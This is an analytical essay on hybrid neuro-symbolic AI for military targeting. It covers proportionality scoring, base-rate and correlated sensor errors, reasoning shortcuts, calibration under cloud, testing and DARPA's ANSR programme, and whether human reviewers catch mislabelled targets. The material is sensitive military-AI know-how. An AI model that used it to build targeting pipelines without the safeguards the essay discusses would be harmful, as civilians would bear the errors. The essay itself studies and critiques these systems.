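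Critics also fear that staff will neglect whatever is hard to score. During the Vietnam War, the US Hamlet Evaluation System scored villages on factors such as enemy presence and government control. Many of the inputs were subjective, and some people manipulated them, so the scores gave a poor picture of conditions in the villages. Ignoring what one cannot measure is now known as the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary of the time. In targeting, the number of people inside a building is easier to score than the loss of their livelihoods or the trauma of the survivors.

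A number can also change how people judge. American forces used to set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher approval. It was sometimes zero, and a value of 30 was reportedly used in the Iraq war. The value was meant to determine who approved an attack and had no legal bearing on whether the attack was proportionate. But an officer who works with a cut-off of 30 may regard 25 deaths as acceptable before considering what the attack would achieve. Psychologists call this pull towards an initial number anchoring. The Pentagon had dropped the values from its doctrine by 2018.

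The most practical worry is that staff may neglect precautions once an attack passes the numerical test. Critics read proportionality as a last safeguard, applied to the harm that remains after a commander has taken all feasible precautions. Suppose a system gives a noon attack on a bridge beside a market a ratio of 0.4, which is within the limit of 0.5. A busy staff may not look for a less harmful option. Yet if the army could wait until three in the morning, when the market is empty, the law would require it to wait. The hybrid framework has a separate test for minimising harm, but that test can only compare options on the system's list. If nobody thought to include a night attack, the noon attack will pass both tests.

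Gunneflo and Noll's *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* complicates the contrast between human judgement and machine calculation. It argues that proportionality and AI decision support fit together so well because both build on cost-benefit analysis. If so, the pressure to quantify comes partly from the legal rule itself, and keeping AI out of targeting would not remove it.

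### What the replies establish

Defenders of such models can point out that armed forces already estimate civilian casualties from the weapon, the building and the population density. Zurek and colleagues note that, when there is time to plan, advanced collateral damage estimation has predicted incidental harm with high accuracy. Critics answer that these tools often leave out secondary explosions and longer-term effects. That is a good reason to improve the tools, but it doesn't show that estimating casualties is wrong in principle. However, existing practice doesn't justify a proportionality score. Investigators can later check an estimate of 12 deaths, but a ratio of 0.4 also depends on how lives are weighed against military advantage.

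A stronger reply is that people can contest an explicit weight. If a formula counts a child's death as 1, Provost and Wijenayake can object and propose a higher number. A commander who decides by intuition also gives children some weight, but nobody can find out how much, and it may change when he is tired or angry. This benefit depends on reviewers seeing the weights, and armies have good reasons to hide them. An enemy who knew that the limit was 0.5, and that an attack on his headquarters had an advantage of 10, could work out that endangering enough civilians to bring the expected harm to six would block the attack. Governments may also be reluctant to put in writing how many lives a museum is worth. Confidential review by independent lawyers would preserve some of the benefit.

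Commanders can also use a model for advice and make the decision themselves. For the attack on the depot, the model could show that the attack passes only if the limit is at least 0.7, and how that figure changes with the weights, instead of labelling the attack "legal" or "illegal". No one would then have to choose *p* in advance, and the commander would see how much the result depends on contested choices. Staff may still rely too heavily on the number, or anchor on it. Commanders could reduce the anchoring by writing down their own judgement before they see the figure. This is feasible when planners have hours, but hardly feasible when a target is about to move.

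Numbers are most useful when nobody has to convert between civilian harm and military advantage. For the two attacks on the bridge, the staff might estimate 12 civilian deaths at noon and 1 at three in the morning. If either attack would close the bridge in time, the night attack is better, and the staff can tell without a unit of military advantage or a value for *p*. Numbers are therefore easiest to justify for choosing precautions, even though critics fear that numbers will displace precautions. A program could also suggest options that the staff had overlooked, such as a different hour, a smaller bomb or an approach from the river side. The choice would then depend on whether the program's casualty estimates were right.

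## How errors pass from the learned part to the rules

If a casualty estimate is too low, every rule that uses it starts from the wrong number. Wrong labels cause the same problem. Suppose a rule permits attacks only on military objectives, and the network labels a bakery as an ammunition store. The log would record that the building was an ammunition store, that ammunition stores are military objectives and that no prohibition applied. A lawyer could follow every step, and the explanation would be faithful, because these steps did produce the decision. But the decision would be wrong, and the log would not show that the building had been mislabelled.

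### When most objects are civilian

Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. Its network catches 95% of the military objects and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilian | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The network classifies 95% of all objects correctly, but only 95 of its 590 flags (16%) are correct. If the system applies its rules as if every flag were correct, its log will contain 495 orderly but wrong explanations of why a civilian object is a lawful target.

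In an area where half the objects are military, the same network would flag 4,750 military objects and 250 civilian ones, so 95% of its flags would be right. To do as well where only 1% are military, it could flag only 5 of the 9,900 civilian objects, so its false-flag rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%.

Replacing the flag with a probability does not solve this. A flag multiplies the odds that an object is military by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If engineers trained the network on equal numbers of military and civilian objects, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. In the drone's area, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise only to 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. A network calibrated to the training mix will still report 95% for these objects. Engineers can correct the figure if they know what share of the objects is military, but in a war they often have to guess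 that share, and it changes when the enemy withdraws.

### Several inputs at once

A legal test usually needs more than one fact, so errors add up, as they did in the drone plan with five skills. If a test uses five inputs and each is independently right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time. With ten inputs, this falls to 60%. Some mistakes are harmless, since an attack on a hospital stays forbidden even if the network misjudges how many vehicles are parked outside. But in the five-input case, nearly a quarter of the logs would still contain at least one false statement.

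Errors are often correlated, because the same smoke or jamming affects several inputs. If all five errors came together, all five inputs would be right 95% of the time, compared with 77% if the errors were independent. In the other 5%, all five would be wrong, leaving no correct input to expose the errors. Correlated errors therefore do the most damage to systems that use one input to check another.

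Suppose the drone gets a second sensor with the same error rates, and the rules count an object as military only if both sensors flag it. The benefit depends on how far they share their errors. In the middle row of this table, something misleads both sensors together in 2% of cases, and their remaining errors are independent:

| Errors of the two sensors | Military objects flagged by both | Civilian objects flagged by both | Share of flags that are right |
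|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Partly shared | 92 | 207 | 31% |
| Identical | 95 | 495 | 16% |

A shared cause of error that operates in only 2% of cases removes most of the benefit of using two sources. A radar and a camera are therefore a better pair than two cameras looking through the same smoke. Two networks trained on the same pictures may also share many mistakes, even if different companies built them.

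### Labels that mean something else

In the coin game described earlier, a network swapped heads and tails and still predicted every result. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The system's decisions are correct and obey the rules, but its intermediate labels, called concepts in this research, do not mean what their names suggest.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from driving. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its network learns only from whether the car should have stopped, and it learns to label pedestrians as red lights. The car still stops whenever it should. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance and add a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians because the network labels them as red lights.

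One attraction of the hybrid was that its rules could be changed without retraining the network, but a shortcut becomes dangerous when the rules change. Suppose a targeting system must hold fire if a building is a hospital or a school, and its network classifies hospitals as schools. Every decision is still right because the rule treats both the same way. Then lawyers add an exception that allows attacks on buildings from which soldiers are firing, but requires a warning first if the building is a hospital. The system attacks a hospital without warning because its network classifies the building as a school.

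The explanations are wrong even before anyone changes a rule. In their research overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out that the car would stop correctly for a pedestrian but give a red light as the reason. Formal proofs are less useful too. A solver could prove that the car stops whenever its network reports a pedestrian, but this would not guarantee that it stops for real pedestrians.

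A network can learn shortcuts when the rules let it reach the right answer from the wrong concepts. The overview shows this with handwritten digits. Suppose the training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes the ambiguity. The network must then read 5 correctly, which forces it to read 4 and 3 correctly, and then 2. No amount of extra data removes the ambiguity in the car example, because pedestrians and red lights always lead to the same action.

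Rules can also be too easy to satisfy. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes models that meet a constraint trivially, without learning the concept behind it. For instance, a network that never reports an ambulance never breaks the rule "if the vehicle is an ambulance, hold fire". According to the paper, this is a particular problem when the rules provide most of the guidance during training.

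### How often shortcuts occur

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of hybrid, including DeepProbLog and networks with a semantic loss, until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each kind. All of the models trained to tell whether three bits contained an odd number of ones had learned a shortcut, as had 83% to 100% of those trained to add two digits, depending on the method. The training data included every possible combination, so missing examples were not the cause. When the researchers made the models process each bit or digit separately, the shortcuts disappeared.

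Separate processing was not enough when the data had gaps. In another test, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The models trained with a semantic loss had F1 scores of 99.3 out of 100 for the sums but 0.2 for the digits. F1 scores penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Military training data probably have similar gaps.

The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, where it had to identify 21 concepts and choose among four actions. It scored 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts. Some of these concepts are hard to recognise, but a network trained directly on them scored 60.3, so difficulty explains only part of the low concept score.

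All these results come from benchmarks, and the 2025 overview acknowledges that it is difficult to gauge how often the problem occurs in real applications. The problem affects only concepts that nobody labelled. The network at the radar post learned from tracks that people had labelled military or civilian, so its "military" category has the intended meaning, even though it sometimes misclassifies a track. A developer who trained a network only on whether commanders had approved past attacks would face the full problem. Such training is tempting because armed forces already have records of decisions, whereas someone has to be paid to label every hospital, vehicle and person in the images.

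### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is concept supervision, which means training the network on labelled concepts as well as on the final decisions. On the driving scenes, it raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 and lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. This loss in action score seems acceptable if investigators will have to rely on the log.

However, labelling takes a lot of work, and ruling out every shortcut may require labelling every combination of concepts, which means about two million combinations for 21 yes/no concepts. Many of the driving scenes also had wrong labels for the concepts behind left turns, and supervision failed for those concepts. Large pretrained models could supply labels with less work, but the overview warns that they can misidentify even basic concepts.

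The method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) needs far fewer labels. It averages a few labelled examples of each concept into a prototype, and the network assigns each input to the concept with the closest prototype. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a task with coloured shapes. The mathematical guarantee assumes that each concept's examples form a separate cluster inside the network, which is easier to achieve for digits than for partly hidden people in a street. The paper also reports improvements on driving scenes, but according to the overview, neither prototypes nor full concept supervision prevents all shortcuts there.

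The overview also discusses remedies that need no concept labels:

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Train on several tasks at once | Concepts must give the right answer in every task | Each task needs its own labels, and a badly chosen pair of tasks leaves shortcuts |
| Process each object separately | The network cannot mix up concepts that belong to different objects | Something must first find the objects in the image |
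| Rebuild the input from the concepts | The network cannot merge two different things into one concept | Hard for real scenes, and two concepts can still swap names |
| Add rules | They can distinguish concepts that the old rules treated alike | Needs expertise, and some rules, such as addition, cannot change |

For digits, training on sums and products together worked almost perfectly, with concept scores of 98 or more for all three methods. The second task for a targeting system is less obvious, but the network could also predict something that differs between hospitals and schools, such as how much traffic a building gets at night.

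Engineers can look for possible reasoning shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether the rules allow more than one way to assign meanings to the concepts. It traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The hold-fire rule has such a symmetry, because exchanging "hospital" and "school" leaves it unchanged. This check needs no images and indicates which concepts most need labels.

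### Whether the probabilities hold up

Rules can allow for mistakes if the network's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the network is right. Of the objects given a 0.8 probability of being military, about 80% should turn out to be military. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A network that assigns 99% confidence to every classification but gets only about 70% of them right has a calibration error of about 29 percentage points.

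*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in hybrid systems. On a digit-addition task, DeepProbLog's calibration error was 2% for the sums but 69% for the digits, so checking only the confidence of the final answers would have missed the problem. For combinations of digits absent from the training data, the calibration error rose to 92% for the sums and 87% for the digits.

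The paper's remedy is to train several networks and push each one to reach the right answers through different concepts. If the rules and data allow a concept only one meaning, the networks all learn that meaning. Otherwise they learn different ones, and the average of their probabilities reflects the uncertainty. This cut the error for digits from 69% to 37%, and from 87% to 38% on the new combinations. On driving scenes it fell from 84% to 58%, which is still far too high for a rule about the use of force. Five to ten networks are enough, but training time grows with their number.

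The disagreement between networks also helps decide what to label. In a test with coloured shapes, people labelled the objects for which the networks' predictions were least certain, and accuracy on the concepts passed 90% after 50 queries. Accuracy levelled off at around 75% when objects were chosen at random or by a single network's confidence. Choosing objects by disagreement therefore considerably reduces the labelling needed for concept supervision.

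A common way to calibrate ordinary networks is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a fixed number before turning them into probabilities. Dividing the scores by 2, for example, turns a probability of 0.97 into 0.85. Engineers choose the number that gives the best calibration on a set of test data. If those data come from clear weather, engineers can't tell from them how overconfident the network will be in cloud.

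*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one model had a calibration error of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Another method, which replaces the last part of the network with a statistical model, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. None of the three methods in the study fully restored calibration. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that adjustments made after training improved calibration considerably when image quality was slightly reduced, but could make it worse than no adjustment when conditions changed severely.

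Calibration methods also do not always carry over to other sensors. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that two methods designed to find objects in flat images performed poorly when used to locate objects in three dimensions. A probability is therefore most trustworthy in conditions similar to those where it was checked.

### Rules that read uncertainty

Suppose a network gives a building a probability of 0.6 of being an arms depot, 0.3 of being a hospital and 0.1 of being a school. A rule that uses only the most likely label treats the building as an arms depot and permits the attack. A rule that uses all the probabilities can block the attack because there is a 40% chance that the building is protected. The highest probability of a hospital at which an attack is still allowed should be far below 50%, because wrongly attacking a hospital is much worse than sparing a depot. A limit of 1% would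 protect more hospitals but also block more lawful attacks, so commanders and lawyers have to choose the limit, as with the one for proportionality.

Even well-calibrated probabilities can mislead if the network reports them separately. Suppose one of two trucks is carrying wounded soldiers and the camera cannot show which. The network gives each truck a probability of 0.5. A program that treats the two as independent calculates a 25% chance that neither truck is carrying wounded, although the real chance is zero. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues cites a proof that, for most kinds of rules, assuming independence prevents a hybrid from correctly representing its uncertainty about shortcuts. Dropping the assumption makes the calculations slower or requires several networks.

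A rule can also abstain and refer the case to a person. If people spent ten minutes on each of the drone's 590 flags, the work would take about 98 hours. If they rejected 90% of the false flags and kept all the correct ones, about 145 flags would remain, about 50 of them on civilian objects. The share of correct flags would rise from 16% to about 66%, which is still too low to justify attacking everything on the list. Reviewers would also need evidence other than the network's label.

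Abstention works only if the network gives low confidence to the cases it is likely to get wrong. A rule that refers cases between 0.5 and 0.95 would never send a reviewer the crippled airliner, which scored 0.97. Heavy cloud may produce many such cases, because it lowers accuracy without lowering confidence enough. It is therefore safer to base some referrals on conditions that the system can measure without the network. A rule could refer every case to a person, or hold fire if the link is down, whenever cloud or jamming exceeds the level at which engineers tested the network. Staff will then have the most cases to review in the worst conditions, and commanders need to plan for that workload.

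### Where the opacity goes

Hagos and Rawat list greater interpretability among the advantages of hybrid systems for armed forces. The step from the intermediate variables to the decision is more interpretable. An investigator can even see what would have changed the decision. For example, the system would have held fire if the probability of a hospital had been 0.02 instead of 0.005.

The step from the image to the 0.005 remains as opaque as before. The investigator also has to ask whether the variable named "hospital" responds to hospitals at all, a question that doesn't arise in a network without named variables. The name can mislead, because people who read "hospital: 0.005" in a log will naturally assume it refers to hospitals. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) calls obtaining good concepts "a far-from-solved problem", both in hybrids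 and in purely neural models.

Still, the network's opacity is easier to deal with when it produces intermediate variables than when it produces a single verdict. People can usually find out whether a building was a hospital, even if they dispute whether an attack was lawful. If the bakery's label was wrong, a photograph of the shopfront is enough to show that the mistake came from the network and not from the rules. To make this check possible, the system must record its intermediate variables together with the images they were based on, and people must compare the two.

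## Testing a hybrid system and assigning responsibility

Comparing the bakery's label with a photograph reveals a mistake only after the system has made it. Engineers have to estimate how often such mistakes will happen before they deploy the system. If a wrongful attack occurs, investigators have to find out which component failed and who should be held responsible.

### Testing the parts

Kwik and colleagues sketch different checks for each part of their framework. In the cognitive part, engineers would test every module for the device's intended purpose and measure its statistical quality, such as how accurately it detects objects in camera images, sound recordings or satellite pictures. In the reasoning part, every legal test would need formal and legal verification, and engineers would run experiments on the software that carries out the tests.

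This division makes sense. Engineers have no written definition of a tank to prove a network against, so they have to test it on examples. With rules, they can prove results for every possible input, as with the solver checks suggested for the proportionality formula, but lawyers still have to confirm that the rules match Article 57.

Engineers can also prove some properties of neural networks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites work that verified safety properties of a learned emergency-braking controller together with a model of the vehicle. But *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) warns that guarantees for networks often rely on simplified assumptions or expensive computation. A proof that slight changes in brightness cannot alter the label "ambulance" does not cover an ambulance half hidden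 under a tree.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

If a component fails at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 trials, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Engineers who see no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

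An army that used such a system for 20,000 decisions a month could still face about 20 failures a month at that limit.

The claim also applies only to the conditions tested. At the radar post, civilian aircraft with silent transponders make up 1% of tracks, so 3,000 ordinary tracks include only about 30 of them. If the network labels all 30 correctly, engineers can claim only that its error rate for such aircraft is below about 10%. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 such tracks, all labeled correctly.

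The trials must also be independent. Three thousand frames from one video show the same street in the same light, so they count for little more than a single trial. An enemy can also choose inputs that make the network fail. If a certain pattern of paint does this, the enemy can put it on every truck, and a failure that was rare in testing becomes common in combat.

### Testing the whole

The sketch by Kwik and colleagues includes no test of the two parts together, although each can pass its own checks and the combined system can still fail. Suppose a network counts the people visible in drone images and is nearly always right. A rule forbids attacks that would kill too many civilians, and a solver has proved that the rule works as intended. But the rule treats the network's count as the number of people in the building. At night, when everyone is indoors, the count is zero, and the system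 permits an attack on a full apartment block.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that engineers write a contract for each component, stating the conditions it needs and what it guarantees about its outputs when those conditions hold. The contract should also define what each output means, including its units, how long it stays valid and how uncertain it is. A component operating in conditions outside its contract should report "unknown". In the apartment example, the contract would state that the count covers only people in view, so a reviewer could see that the rule needs a different number.

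Contracts catch only the mismatches that somebody thought to describe, so engineers also need end-to-end tests. These run the complete system, from raw sensor data to decision, in staged situations where testers know the truth and count the wrong decisions. Zheng and colleagues suggest judging these tests by the objects, relations and events they cover, and concentrating on cases near the system's limits. Counting how many of a network's units the tests activate is less useful, because activating more units does not necessarily uncover more faults.

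Methods for proving properties of a complete hybrid are at an early stage. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) calls this area "largely under-explored". *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) notes that there are many claims that hybrids are trustworthy, but no full empirical study of whether they are.

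### DARPA's ANSR programme

DARPA's programme on hybrid systems was meant to supply some of this evidence. Its call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), defines a system as trustworthy if it withstands changed conditions and deliberate attacks, comes with a framework for weighing evidence about its safety, and behaves predictably relative to a specification.

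The test mission is to survey a dense city. A person marks an area, and a drone explores it on its own and builds a picture of friendly, hostile and neutral actors. The drone would also carry an "effects payload", which in military usage can mean a weapon, and a person would supervise the payload's release.

DARPA planned three phases over four years. Teams would develop separate abilities in simulation, combine them in simulated missions, and then run live flight exercises at military sites. A red team would try to disprove the teams' claims, for example by changing the types and movements of objects in a scene. The target was to keep the resulting loss of performance below 5%. For comparison, DARPA expected ordinary machine learning to recognise about 60% of objects in video and at most 30–40% of activities.

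DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the teams:

- The University of California, Los Angeles, the University of Central Florida, Monash University and Carnegie Mellon University develop hybrid algorithms.
- SRI International, Vanderbilt University, the University of California, Berkeley, and Collins Aerospace develop both algorithms and methods for assuring them.
- Systems & Technology Research (STR) builds the test missions.
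- APL, which ran the dogfight trials, evaluates the results.

Since four organisations work on both the systems and the methods for vouching for them, a separate evaluator is important.

Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* uses Pentagon budget documents to give the programme's funding as $9.6 million for fiscal year 2023, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for 2025 and $4 million for 2026, or about $47 million in all. Its analyst suspects that funding drops in 2026 partly because the programme is near completion. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (DARPA)* gives SRI's share as $5.4 million.

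No programme-level results appear to be public, including the red team's findings or any comparison with the 5% target. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes the test environment for the programme's first evaluation but reports no scores. The environment offered more than 9,000 variations of a search in a simulated suburb, with different weather, light, flight paths and camera noise. Even if a system completed all of them without error, that would be little evidence of how it would perform in a different town.

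Teams also used the environment to test flying and perception separately. In the flying tests, the simulator reported the target's true position as soon as a camera had it in view. In the perception tests, the drone followed a path that was certain to pass the target. Each arrangement removed the errors that the other half of the system would cause. Keno and colleagues leave combining the two halves to later work.

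One funded team has published its own results. Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *NEUSIS*, built a drone system that had five minutes to find particular cars, such as "a red SUV", in a simulated neighbourhood 500 metres square. Its perception component combines neural networks with program code that a language model writes. A rule-based planner chooses where to search. Between them, a world model keeps track of sightings, combines them by probability and discards impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall. The researchers swapped these components for standard ones to see what each contributed:

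| Planner | Perception | World model | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | 29.6% |
| New | Standard | No | 31.7% |
| Standard | New | No | 36.2% |
| Standard | New | Yes | 36.3% |
| New | New | No | 40.3% |
| New | New | Yes | 61.8% |

The world model added almost nothing with the standard planner but more than 21 percentage points with the new one, probably because the new planner's routes showed the cars from more angles and gave the model more sightings to combine. Testing the world model with only one planner would have given a badly wrong estimate of its value.

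The hybrid found about twice as many targets as the standard system, but Cai and colleagues tested it only in simulation and gave it an accurate map of walls, trees and roads. Their measure also does little to penalise false reports, and only about 60% of the identifications in the full system's final reports were right. That error rate may be tolerable in a search for a missing person, but not when choosing what to attack.

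Vanderbilt University's project page *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)* states that the expected advantages of hybrid systems "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples".

### What an update does to the evidence

If engineers retrain the network that recognises ambulances, earlier test results and any thresholds based on them may no longer hold, as at the radar post. The count of failure-free trials restarts from zero, so an army that updates its network every week would need 3,000 new trials a week to keep claiming a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. That may be possible in a simulator, but probably not with real aircraft. Retraining also may not fix the fault that prompted it, as DARPA's *ANSR* points out.

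Proofs about the rules remain valid when the network changes because they hold for any input the network might supply. This is the main way separate modules reduce verification work. Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers may not need to reverify the whole system if they can show that the new component meets the same contract as the old one.

However, a new component can meet its contract and still make the system worse. Suppose the contract allows the network to miss at most 10 ambulances in 1,000, and a heat sensor provides a second check:

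| Network | Ambulances missed by the network | Of these, recognised by the heat sensor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| New | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The new network makes fewer mistakes, but it makes them in cases where the heat sensor also fails, so the system overlooks four times as many ambulances. Engineers could add shared errors to the contract, but only those they anticipate. Keeping a fixed set of end-to-end cases and rerunning it after every update is safer.

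Changing a rule usually requires less work. In *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026), a system that picks landing sites for drones, experts review misclassified sites and the rules behind each verdict, then revise the rules in simulation. The perception network stays the same, so its accuracy figures remain valid. Engineers still have to rerun the end-to-end cases, since a new rule can expose a reasoning shortcut.

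Updates also affect the legal review of a weapon. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that one review before deployment is not enough for models that change afterwards, and that states may need to review them repeatedly. To keep this manageable, reviewers could approve a contract and its tests, let engineers install any network that passes, and review again only when the contract changes. The tests would have to include the complete system, as the ambulance example shows.

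A review can also become outdated without any change to the software. Assaad and Dorsey point out that Project Maven began as a video analysis tool and that its operators later used it for targeting. In their view, the Israeli targeting systems Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed a formal review, and the greater problem was how staff used them, particularly the speed and the number of targets. A review of the software alone would miss this, so end-to-end tests should include the people who will use the system, working at a realistic pace.

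### Following responsibility after a wrongful strike

Suppose a hybrid system proposes an attack on a building, a commander approves it, and 14 civilians die. Besides the sensor data, model versions and warnings that any investigation needs, a hybrid's log should contain every label and score, the exact rules in force and who had set their limits. It would also record what appeared on the commander's screen, and when he approved the attack. Investigators could then compare these entries with what they know about the building:

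| What investigators find | Likely source of the error | Whom they would question |
|---|---|---|
| The image clearly shows a bakery, but the label is "ammunition store: 0.98" | Sensor model | Its developers and testers |
| The label is right, but the system predicted 1 death, and its predictions for similar attacks were also too low | Scores | The people who built the scoring model |
| The labels and scores are right, but the rule permits an attack that the law forbids | Rule | Its author, the programmer and the lawyer who approved it |
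| Everything else is right, but the commander raised the harm limit or dismissed a warning | Commander | The commander |

A single prediction that looks wrong is weak evidence that a model is biased. If the system gave 14 deaths a probability of 5% and 14 people died, the prediction may still have been right, since outcomes with that probability should occur in about one attack in 20. Investigators need to compare predictions with outcomes across many attacks to distinguish bias from bad luck.

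Investigators can also correct one entry and run the system again. If changing the label to "bakery" stops the attack, the wrong label was a cause. But this method can mislead when there are several errors. Suppose the rule allows an attack if either of two networks reports weapons in a building, and both were wrong. The rule would still allow the attack if only one report were corrected, so neither error would appear to be a cause. Investigators therefore also have to try combinations of corrections.

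Even a complete log can't establish who is guilty; it only identifies the faulty component. The commander remains legally responsible for the attack, so a wrong label does not automatically excuse him. If his screen displayed the shopfront and he approved the attack within four seconds, the log is strong evidence against him. If the screen displayed only "0.98", investigators should also ask who bought a tool that hid this information and who decided that he could rely on it.

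The log often doesn't contain those answers. In his Brussels slides, Kwik divides the people who need to consider legal compliance into developers, acquisition and evaluation staff, commanders, and operators. One question for acquisition staff is what limits to set for operators. If the developers had tested a network only in deserts and said so, but the acquisition staff never passed the warning on, the log of an attack in a city would contain no record of this. Investigators would need the test reports, instructions and correspondence, and the armed force under investigation usually holds all of them.

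The log also cannot show whether the commander believed the label or approved the attack out of habit, or whether a reasonable commander would have hesitated.

### Whether people use explanations and advice well

Both the case for readable rules and the commander's role as a safeguard assume that people notice mistakes. Experiments give reason to doubt this.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants either could see how much each input counted or were given a black box. Those who saw the transparent model with two inputs were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good. Participants with transparent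 models were also worse at correcting large mistakes, such as the model's price for an apartment with an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them.

This is awkward for hybrid systems, since a transparent rule is supposed to help people catch errors. The participants were not officers or experts, and nobody's life depended on their estimates. Even so, an army should not assume that showing operators the rule will improve their judgement. In one of the later experiments, pointing out an apartment's unusual features helped people notice the problem, so a warning such as "no transponder reply, 40 km off route" may be more useful than the full formula.

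In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a military scenario, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make operators trust AI more without improving their judgement. The respondents were members of the public, and trained officers might behave differently.

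*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding a person tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

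For targeting, the most useful reviewer is someone who knows something the system does not, such as an officer who can telephone the airport or a local liaison who knows the bakery. A second person looking at the same score on the same screen adds little. Apart from any effect on average accuracy, a reviewer also matters because the law requires someone who can refuse an attack and answer for approving one.

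### False authority or an opening for challenge

Critics of readable rules can cite these results. A log that cites Article 57 and lists five passed tests looks like a legal opinion, and a tired officer may treat it as one, although every test depends on a neural network's estimate. Wood's fear that armed forces will reduce explainability to a formality applies here too. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that designers can build real safeguards for proportionality into a system. If they are right, the log entry "proportionality: passed" overstates what the software can do.

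Defenders reply that nobody can challenge a rule they cannot read. Kwik and colleagues consider the separation of legal tests from the rest a notable strength of their framework, and the misprint in the later version supports their view. Assaad and Dorsey also want designers to build in explainability and auditability from the start, and they consider models poorly suited to military decisions if nobody can question them.

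The two sides mostly have different readers in mind. Someone with an afternoon, some made-up numbers to test and a reason to look for faults can easily find the misprint. An operator with ten seconds has none of these, and the apartment experiments suggest that showing him the formula could even make him worse at spotting a bad result. So the full rules should go to reviewers before deployment and to investigators afterwards, while the operator sees the photograph, the unusual facts about the case and any information the system lacks.

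The wording on the screen can also limit the false authority. "No rule forbids this attack if the building is an ammunition store; nobody has confirmed that it is" is as accurate as "lawful target", and it shows the officer what to check. An army could test reviewers by inserting known errors into training exercises, such as a bakery labelled as an ammunition store, and counting how many they catch. If reviewers approve nearly all of these errors, their signatures are poor evidence that anyone has challenged the system.
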